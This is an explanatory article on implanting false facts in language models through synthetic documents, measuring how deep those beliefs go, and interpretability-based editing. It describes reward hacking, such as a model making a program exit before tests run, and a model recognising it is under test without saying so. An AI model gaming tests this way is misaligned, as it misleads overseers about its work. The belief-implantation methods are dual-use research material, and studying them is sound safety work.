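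Documents worked better when they agreed with the description and stated the fact directly. Realism mattered much less, and replacing real institutions with invented ones made no difference. A note saying the document was false weakened the belief only for the most implausible facts.

Other researchers have found the same weakness, which they call negation neglect. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, they trained models on documents that both made and denied six false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres. Even when the documents gave specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, the models believed the claims 39.9% of the time on average. Documents that keep repeating that Google does not own Bell Labs could therefore strengthen the error. Documents that take Nokia's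 ownership for granted are probably safer.

### Twenty-four facts, three methods

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false facts in four categories, which differ in how much existing knowledge the training has to overcome.

| Category | Example | Knowledge that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
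| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and compared the results with those of two other methods, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of the fact into single-sentence claims and edited those into the model.

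This is a hard test for AlphaEdit because it links a short subject to a short object, and many claims in such a description don't have that form. Several claims may also share a subject, and edits that share a subject can disturb one another in related methods such as MEMIT. Using more rewrites of each claim didn't help. The comparison shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a detailed story, which is a different task from correcting the name of a company's owner.

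### Belief depth

The researchers say that a model believes a fact if it treats the fact like something it learned in its original training. They measure the depth of a belief by whether the model uses the fact in other contexts, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it as true in its internal activity.

To test whether the model would use a false fact in other contexts, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run. Both prompting and document training made the model use most of the facts in such answers, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. A language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. It skipped unclear answers, so the results don't show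 how often the false fact had no visible effect.

The researchers challenged both models trained on documents containing a false fact and models that were only prompted with it. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find errors in a text containing the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, except for some of the egregious facts, and often tried to persuade the second model. Even this much training can leave a model with different answers in different formats, since the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

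Long reasoning did little to weaken the beliefs. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its answer in at most 10% of cases. When reasoning about cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F. By contrast, the reasoning model edited with ROME often returned to the old fact. The documents probably made the difference by supplying details that the model uses to argue for the new fact as it reasons. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training also gives models little practice in questioning their own beliefs.

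Other researchers have had less success getting models to use implanted facts. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, mainly with OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The models often recalled a fact when asked about it but didn't use it in tasks where it mattered. Writing documents that resembled the task helped, as did leaving out the marker, one of the safeguards against overuse. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed how models answered directly related questions but not what they did in tasks.

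### Truth probes

Both the tests of use and the tests of resistance measure behaviour, which a model might change without changing what it represents as true. A truth probe looks at the model's internal activity instead. It takes the vector a that the model computes at the end of a statement and calculates

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Researchers fit w and b using statements they know to be true or false, while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

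Slocum and colleagues fitted a standard probe to 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. The probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious facts. This happened after both prompting and document training.

There could still be a difference that general-knowledge questions don't reveal. The researchers therefore fitted a second, adversarial probe to examples that included implanted facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they fitted the probe to the other 59 and tested it on the one left out.

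An example with two-number vectors shows how the two probes can disagree. Scores above zero mean "true".

| Statement | Vector | Standard probe: first number | Adversarial probe: first number minus twice the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted falsehood | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The second number is zero for every ordinary statement, so using it would not improve the standard probe. The adversarial probe is fitted on data that includes implanted falsehoods, and it learns to detect them from the second number.

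The adversarial probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, so only the most plausible falsehoods passed this test as real knowledge.

This doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the others. The researchers found that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The generated documents contained far more words for surprise than web pages do, so the probe may have responded to how the documents presented a fact. Including true implanted facts rules out a probe that recognises generated text in general, but perhaps not one that recognises text about surprising claims.

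### A deep belief that later training ignores

All three measures test the model after the document training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether the belief also affects what the model learns next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in unrelated situations, another case of emergent misalignment. Telling the model in its training prompts that such tricks are acceptable can prevent this wider misalignment.

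Jose and Stastny put the same message into about 56,000 documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even in debates and under adversarial instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, where it learned to cheat. If the new belief had replaced the old association between cheating and bad behaviour, the model should not have become misaligned. But its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

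Documents did succeed in creating a new association. One model was trained on documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. When it learned to cheat, it also gave more answers that judged actions this way. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, such documents can add an association but do not easily override an existing one.

The study covers one model and one training environment, and it concerns an attitude to cheating rather than a fact such as who owns Bell Labs. The documents also raised the score on one misalignment test before any reinforcement learning, though the groups still differed when the researchers excluded that test. Still, a corrected model that passes every test of belief depth may keep the old association and generalise from it in later training.

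### Traces in unrelated text

A model trained on 40,000 documents about one subject tends to bring it up. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. A model trained this way might mention Relyvrio when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The marker and web pages reduced such mentions but did not eliminate them.

The tendency is also visible inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, 20 of which had learned false facts from documents (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference between the two models' internal vectors at each of the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the averaged differences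 corresponded to words about its subject, such as "culinary" for a model trained on the cake documents. When the researchers added one of these differences to that model's internal vectors and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

They then gave GPT-5 these results and let it put five questions to each pair of models. It identified at least the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

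The cause seems to be that all the training documents share a subject. A constant shift towards baking makes every document a little easier to predict, so gradient steps produce that shift. Removing it made the models worse at predicting the training documents, but two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the shift were a form of overfitting.

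Mixing ordinary text into the training documents removes most of the traces. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could at best name the general subject. But in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the extra text also weakened the implanted fact. Minder and colleagues caution that other side effects may remain.

Neighbouring beliefs can shift too. Informal experiments used truth probes on Llama models with three and eight billion parameters, trained on documents about cakes, an invented dwarf planet or a false claim about mathematics. Training on the cake documents raised the probe's average reading for related statements by 0.27 in the smaller model, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the larger model that average hardly changed, although the reading for the implanted belief itself rose by 0.38. Training on any of the false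 facts also narrowed the gap between the readings for plainly true and plainly false statements. In the larger model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so the change of subject may explain part of the effect.

Højmark and Scheurer found that after document training, 2–10% of outputs from gpt-oss-120b could trail off into gibberish, seemingly because the model had lost the ability to end an answer. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights, almost never did this.

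### Facts supplied in the prompt

Each new fact normally needs its own documents and training run. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a special section of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in that section. Then they put new facts in the section and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning that they came from the prompt. The rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

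The new beliefs held up less well when challenged than those from separate document training. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the rate stayed at or below 20% because the model usually cited the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to stop the eight-billion-parameter model from mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores. They acknowledge that this trains the model on the behaviour they use to measure belief.

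The comparison also found that the usual method made models more likely to accept invented things as real. Models were asked whether various things existed, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8% of being real. In 25 models, each trained on documents about a single false fact, the average was 34%. These models still recognised real things as real, but the gap in average probability between real and invented things fell from 0.938 to 0.620. In the model trained to accept facts from its prompt, the gap was 0.842.

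A corrected model with this problem could name the right owner of Bell Labs and still treat a nonexistent company as real. A test that covered only true facts would miss this error.

### Correcting an error instead of implanting one

Nearly all of these experiments implant falsehoods, and correcting an error may be easier. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to the false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in success on most of their tests. Other facts in the model can support a true correction. Adding a missing fact, such as a stranger's birthday, resembles implanting an event from after the training data ends, which is the easiest category to implant.

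An error that rests on a strong association, like the one between Bell Labs and Google, could be harder to correct for the reason Jose and Stastny give. A reader of the forum post *Negation neglect* noted that models firmly believe true events that would have seemed implausible beforehand, which suggests that original training can establish facts that generated documents would struggle to implant. The true facts in the adversarial probe experiment served only as a control, so they don't show how well the method corrects real mistakes.

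### Eighty dollars a fact

Writing 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, cost Slocum and colleagues roughly $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model. Beliefs usually began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a plausible correction might need only a quarter as many. At $80 each, documents for 10,000 corrections would cost $800,000 before any training, whereas MEMIT inserted as many facts into GPT-J within hours. But a model trained on the documents can use the new fact in a budget estimate and defend it in an argument, which small edits have rarely achieved.

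Training on thousands of documents doesn't reveal which weights were wrong, because gradient steps change whatever weights help the model predict the documents. Slocum and colleagues instilled strong beliefs even with rank-1 adapters when they trained them for ten passes through the documents. An adapter this small can still change every entry of the matrix it modifies.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) came closer to finding where a newly trained fact takes effect. They fine-tuned four small models on invented facts, such as which actors had starred together in a film. Then they ran the original models with the fine-tuned weights swapped in at chosen tokens. Swapping them in at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer gave the models almost all of the new knowledge. Swapping them in everywhere else gave the models almost none of it.

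In some cases either place was enough by itself, so a model can have two ways to recall the same fact. At the last token, the experiments traced recall partly to the MLP blocks in the final layers. Each block has millions of weights, and the method doesn't show which ones an editor would have to change.

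## Why a model says 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Someone who knows why a model gives a wrong answer might also know which weights to change. In one much-studied error, several language models from 2024 answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's answers from what happens inside it, have proposed more than one reason.

### September 11 and Bible verses

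In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released Monitor, an interface that shows which neurons are active while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers a question. The model has about 460,000 neurons in its MLP blocks, too many to examine by hand. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a language model to write a short description of each one. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

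When the model was asked about 9.8 and 9.11, the active neurons included a group related to the September 11 attacks and another related to Bible verses. The model may have been ordering the numbers like dates or verses, since 9/11 comes after 9/8 in a calendar and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 in a Bible. When Transluce's researchers suppressed neurons in these groups, the model gave the right answer. Suppressing a neuron overrides its output while the model runs, for example by setting it to zero, but doesn't change the weights.

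A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's founding letter, describes using the same approach on a spelling question. Llama had answered that "berry" has no r's. The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is short for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly counted two.

### Testing the explanation

One corrected answer is weak evidence for an explanation. The question about 9.8 has only two likely answers, so almost any disturbance could tip the model from one to the other. If the Bible neurons really cause the error, several other things should be true:

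- Suppressing random groups of equally active neurons should not correct the answer.
- The correction should work for other pairs of numbers, in either order. A model that had merely started to prefer shorter numbers would also choose 9.8, but it would wrongly choose 9.3 over 9.85.
- Raising the activity of the same neurons should produce the error in prompts that the model normally gets right.
- The explanation should predict errors that rival explanations don't. One rival is that models represent a number digit by digit instead of as a quantity, and so compare 11 with 8.

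Anyone suppressing these neurons also has to check the prompts where they are useful. If a user asks whether Bible verse 9:8 or 9:11 comes later, the right answer is 9:11, and suppressing the Bible neurons could make the model get it wrong. Suppressing the neurons for "Rs" could likewise cause errors on questions about Indian prices. This doesn't matter when correcting a single answer, because the next prompt can run without the suppression. A company that wanted a permanent correction would have to accept these errors or find a way to recognise the prompts that need the correction.

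### One question in two formats

The error can also depend on the prompt's format. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always answered wrongly when the question came in a question-and-answer format, and always answered correctly when the prompt was plainer and ended in "Answer:".

Sandoval found that in layer 10, tokens belonging to the format received 75.6% of the attention in the failing prompt and 59.4% in the working one. Varying this share between 40% and 60% had no effect on the answer. Sandoval also picked out eight neurons that seemed overactive in a failing format and moved their activity towards its values in the working one, but this did not correct the error.

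Sandoval corrected the model's answer by recording the output of the layer-10 attention block on the working prompt and inserting it into a run on the failing prompt, much as causal tracing restores a vector from a clean run. Inserting the failing prompt's output into a run on the working prompt made the model give the wrong answer. The same method failed at layers 9 and 11, and replacing the entire state of a layer produced gibberish.

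Testing in both directions is the right way to establish a cause, but the study's results are much less certain than they sound. It reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the model always picked its most probable token, so these were close to 1,000 repeats of a single run. It also reports success on 80% of the five number pairs it tested, but three of those pairs never failed without the transplant. Of the two that did, the transplant corrected 9.8 and 9.11 but not 10.9 and 10.11. The appendix gives error rates such as 95% and 25% for other models from ten runs each, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%. The claim in the title, that even-numbered attention heads compare numbers and odd-numbered ones do not, needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

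### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons can be a poor unit for such explanations because superposition lets many concepts share a neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these concepts. It replaces a list of neuron or vector values with a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

Building one takes five steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the vector x at one layer.
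2. Compute the activity of each feature as fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ). The autoencoder learns the vector eᵢ and the number bᵢ.
3. Rebuild the original vector by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity: x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ.
4. Train all these numbers to reduce the error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty on the total activity. The penalty keeps most features at zero. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the most active features.
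5. Read the texts in which a feature is most active, and give it a label.

The autoencoders that Sandoval used for Llama-3.1-8B have 32,768 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers, and they keep 50 features active at a time.

Even if the autoencoder has learned the three colour patterns perfectly and uses them in both step 2 and step 3, it can fail to rebuild the outputs of the two neurons that represent the colours. For pure red, (1, 0), the red feature is 1, the others are zero, and the rebuilt vector is exact. For full red plus full blue, the neurons' outputs are (1/2, −√3/2). The autoencoder then finds the right colours at half strength, with red and blue at 1/2 each and green at zero, so the rebuilt vector is only half as long as the original. The missing half is reconstruction error, which no feature accounts for.

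A feature's label is also a guess until someone tests it. Sandoval labelled one feature a "magnitude comparator" because of when it was active, and acknowledges that such labels still need causal tests.

### Attribution graphs

Features describe what is active at one layer, and an attribution graph shows how features at different layers lead to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

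Researchers first train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output instead of rebuilding the vector it receives. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Together, the features substitute for the MLP blocks.

The researchers then run one prompt and hold two things fixed. The attention weights keep the values they had on this prompt, and an error term supplies whatever the features miss, so that the substitute gives exactly the original output. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a sum, and every earlier feature has a definite share in it:

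contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

Removing the small contributions leaves a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the next token. Researchers label the features, merge similar ones and check the result by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

When researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active in all three languages. These activated a feature for largeness, and other features then put the answer into the language of the question.

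Without its error terms, the substitute is only a rough copy. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, an outside replication, reports that its best cross-layer transcoder reached 59% accuracy on the next token, which Goodfire describes as consistent with Anthropic's results. On the remaining tokens, the features alone would have predicted a different token.

### A name that switches off the refusal

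In the best-known use of these graphs, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes up a fact and sometimes answers that it doesn't know.

The researchers found that the model declines to answer questions of this kind by default. A group of features that lead to "I can't answer" is active unless a second group, the known-entity features, switches it off when the model recognises a name. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name, the refusal features switch off, and it answers basketball. For Michael Batkin, an invented person, the refusal features stay active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess.

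The model can give an invented answer when it has learned to recognise a person's name but has learned little else about them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write.

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows the mechanism:

refusal = max(0, 3 − 4 × recognition)

For an unknown name, recognition is 0 and refusal is 3. For Michael Jordan, recognition is 1, and refusal is 0 because 3 − 4 is negative. If Karpathy's name has a recognition of 0.9, refusal is also 0, because 3 − 3.6 is negative. The formula depends on how familiar the name is, not on whether the model has stored the fact in question.

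An attribution graph can also miss a cause. In the Michael Jordan example, the absence of a refusal explains why the model answered, but a graph built only from active features and their contributions would not include the refusal. Researchers can find this cause by comparing the prompt with one the model refuses to answer.

As with a stranger's birthday, the model probably has no false fact about Karpathy to correct. Fixing the answer requires either adding the missing fact or giving the model a better signal that it lacks that fact.

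Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were among the successes. A person needed several hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Better readings of activity

Since then, tools for reading a model's activity have improved more than the graphs themselves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns an internal vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt vector as close to the original as possible.

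During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions. A description could omit something important or include something false and still help the second copy, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a vector at an intermediate layer would make more likely in the output. It averages this effect over many positions in many texts, and some positions add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar vectors, makes a separate estimate for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. They report, as an early result, that this version more reliably detected intermediate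 steps in a model's reasoning than the original did, such as a name the model needs but never writes.

A tool like this could show whether a model represents a date or a Bible verse halfway through comparing the numbers, but it would not identify the weights that produce that representation.

### Activity on one prompt, weights on every prompt

All these tools describe activity, which the model computes afresh for each prompt, but an edit changes weights, which the model uses for every prompt. Even with a complete and correct explanation of one wrong answer, an editor therefore can't tell what else a change would affect.

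The refusal formula makes the difference concrete. To stop the model from inventing a paper by Karpathy, someone could raise the refusal feature's activity on that one prompt. Nothing else would change. To correct the model permanently, they could raise the constant in the formula from 3 to 4:

| Name | Recognition | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 0 | 3 | 4 |
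| Andrej Karpathy | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A scientist whose papers the model knows | 0.95 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model now hesitates on questions about Karpathy, as intended, but also on questions about another scientist that it could have answered correctly. Both names depend on the same constant, and the graph for the question about Karpathy doesn't contain the other scientist.

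A second obstacle is that the features in an attribution graph belong to the transcoder, a separate network that imitates the MLP blocks. The model itself has no weight that corresponds to "known entity". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives this mismatch as one reason such explanations are hard to turn into precise, predictable edits.

### Splitting the weights

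Their alternative, parameter decomposition, divides up the weights instead of the activity. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, the same form as a ROME update. It measures how much of direction v is in the incoming vector and outputs a proportional amount of direction u. The remainder Δ should be close to zero. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for concepts in superposition.

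Any matrix can be split in this way in endless ways, and most are meaningless. The method looks for a split in which each prompt needs only a few pieces:

1. A second network estimates the importance g of each piece for each token of a prompt, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (it can't).
2. The method weakens the pieces by multiplying each by a number between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays whole, while a piece with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish.
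3. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates so that the weakened model still gives nearly the same output as the original.
4. Penalties push the importance values towards zero and discourage pieces that many different prompts need.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version, weakened the unimportant pieces by random amounts. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary that searches for the most harmful combination.

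The adversary matters because a split can pass easier tests and still be wrong. Suppose one piece adds five points to an answer and another takes five away. Removing only one shifts the answer by five points, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant pieces together would not detect the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a split with one made-up piece for each training prompt, built to reproduce the model's output on that prompt. This split would match the model on every training prompt but contain no information about how the model works. Requiring that the pieces be removable in any combination rules out such a split.

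### Ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a complete language model, which had not been done with earlier versions. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, so a 200-billion-parameter model is about 3,000 times larger. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 were needed for each token.

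Many pieces had a recognisable role. For example, some were active only at angle brackets, and others inside any unclosed bracket. In the attention blocks, a single role was typically spread over several heads, so studying one head at a time would have shown only part of it.

The split is still an approximation. With all the pieces but not the remainder, the model predicts text almost as well as the original. With only the important pieces, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. The adversary also finds weaknesses if it searches long enough. After 20 steps, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure where zero means identical. After 320 steps, it differed by 40, so removing certain supposedly unimportant pieces together ruins the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good split has to survive every possible attack,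 but they want theirs to survive stronger ones.

One of their case studies shows how misleading a short explanation can be. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Under a lenient test, a graph with just 14 pieces is enough to predict the bracket, but it fails completely when the adversary weakens the other pieces. The researchers switched off the pieces they had found in the output of the first attention stage that carries information about the opening bracket. The probability of ">" fell to 0.015 in the original model but stayed close to 1 in a version stripped down to the important pieces. Anyone who studied only the stripped-down version would have concluded that this stage was irrelevant.

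### Every emoticon looks surprised

The goal of a hand-editing test on the same model was to make it complete every emoticon with the letter "o", so that ":" always became the surprised face ":o". This is difficult because colons and semicolons mostly appear in text unrelated to emoticons, so the edit must not apply every time one appears.

Six pieces in one MLP matrix were active on the first character of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. The researchers chose one of them and left its reading direction v alone, so it would still respond to the same places in a text. They replaced only its writing direction u with one that raises the score of "o":

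new W = W − uvᵀ + u′vᵀ

Researchers have been looking for this kind of edit. Someone identified a small part of the weights by its function and correctly predicted what changing it would do. The reading direction, v, also gives some idea of which other prompts will change, because the edit has little effect when v is nearly absent from the incoming vector.

Bushnaq and colleagues also used ordinary training to produce the same behaviour, fitting LoRA adapters to the same matrix with a penalty for changing anything else. An adapter trained on 947 examples was better than the manual edit at writing "o" while leaving other text alone, both near the emoticons and across the whole dataset. An adapter trained on only ten examples was better near the emoticons but worse across the dataset, so the manual edit may be most useful when examples are scarce.

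The researchers say they cherry-picked emoticons because a few pieces seemed to deal with nothing else. They also used the first editing technique they tried, and a better one may close the gap. But an emoticon is a simple pattern of punctuation, and nobody has shown that a fact such as who owns Bell Labs would have its own piece. A four-layer model is also too small to store many such facts.

### Whether a full account is possible

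Researchers disagree about whether this work can lead to a full account of a large model. Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, now puts most of its effort into other work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

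Difficulty was only one reason Anthropic moved away from trying to decompose a model completely. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached an answer. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases in which its models have misbehaved, and translating a model's activity into text has been more productive for this than a complete decomposition. The company now uses such tools as the basis for monitors it runs on its models, though Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier, when it gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems where it could measure progress.

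The change of direction matters more for editing than for safety monitoring. A monitor can work without a full account because it only has to detect a problem when one occurs. Someone who wants to change one answer and nothing else needs to know what the weights do on all the other prompts.

Cammarata is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

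On this view, superposition was mostly a misreading, because neurons that seem to combine unrelated things usually began by detecting one thing and then came to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one treats as a single function.

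testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises this work but points out that interpretability was supposed to anticipate what models do in situations nobody has examined. A neuron's description comes from the texts that researchers have looked at. If the neuron behaves differently on other texts, the description will be wrong there, and an edit based on it could fail in the same places.

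Facts would not necessarily be easy to edit even if each neuron had a clear function. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to related people and to campaign hats. Changing its weights to correct one fact about Trump could also affect how the model handles those people and hats. Similarly, removing a neuron for Bible verses may be the wrong way to fix the 9.11 error, even if it is clear what the neuron responds to.

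Bushnaq and colleagues still aim for a full account and want to apply their method to larger models. They also suggest two less demanding steps for people who only want to make an edit. One is to decompose a model using only texts relevant to the behaviour in question, which would avoid the need to find every piece. The other is to train a LoRA adapter restricted to the directions of chosen pieces, so that people decide where the change applies and gradient steps determine its size.

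## Editing models built from many experts

Most of the editing studies described so far used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A model with 200 billion needs far more memory and probably has a different design, called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the weights. ROME and MEMIT rely on every token using the same matrices, so they can't be applied to this design without changes.

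### Memory at 200 billion parameters

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of such a model take up 400 gigabytes. A high-end research GPU has 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes at least five of them. Full fine-tuning takes eight times as much memory, because training with Adam, a common optimizer, typically keeps several numbers for each parameter:

| What training keeps | Bytes per parameter | At 200 billion parameters |
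|---|---|---|
| The weight | 2 | 400 GB |
| Its slope | 2 | 400 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weight | 4 | 800 GB |
| Adam's running average of the slope | 4 | 800 GB |
| Adam's running average of the squared slope | 4 | 800 GB |
| Total | 16 | 3.2 TB |

That is 40 GPUs, before counting the internal activity that training has to keep for each batch of text.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes research on models above 70 billion parameters as much harder than research on smaller ones, because researchers have to split the model across many devices and adapt their experiment to the split. The paper also surveys 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

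Editing research has the same constraint. *CounterMoral* (2026) used the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL for its main experiments because only one 40-gigabyte GPU was available. The "larger model" in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) has 13 billion parameters.

Low-rank adapters avoid most of the extra memory, because frozen weights need no slopes or running averages. If the adapters have 0.4% as many parameters as the model, as in the rank-8 example, they add 800 million numbers. At 16 bytes each, that is about 13 gigabytes on top of the model's 400. But adapters use less memory because they limit the form of the change, which an editor can do without knowing where the mistake is.

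Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that ROME and AlphaEdit are infeasible in practice on larger models because of the matrices they have to compute. Memory doesn't seem to rule them out. If each of a layer's keys had 50,000 numbers, the matrix C would have 2.5 billion entries and take up 10 gigabytes. Time is a bigger obstacle, but not a prohibitive one for a few corrections. *O-Edit* (2024) reports that ROME and MEMIT needed about 2.5 hours for 1,500 edits to models with seven and eight billion parameters, or six seconds per edit. If time grew in proportion to parameter count, an edit to a 200-billion-parameter model would take about two and a half minutes.

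### How a mixture of experts works

Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, name DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss among the current models with this design. It replaces the MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that chooses a few of them for each token:

1. The router computes a score for each expert, sₙ = u·eₙ, where u is the token's vector and eₙ is a vector the router has learned for expert n.
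2. It keeps the experts with the highest scores.
3. A softmax over these scores gives each chosen expert a weight gₙ, and the weights sum to one.
4. The layer outputs the weighted sum v = Σ gₙWₙkₙ, where kₙ is the key inside expert n and Wₙ is that expert's second matrix.

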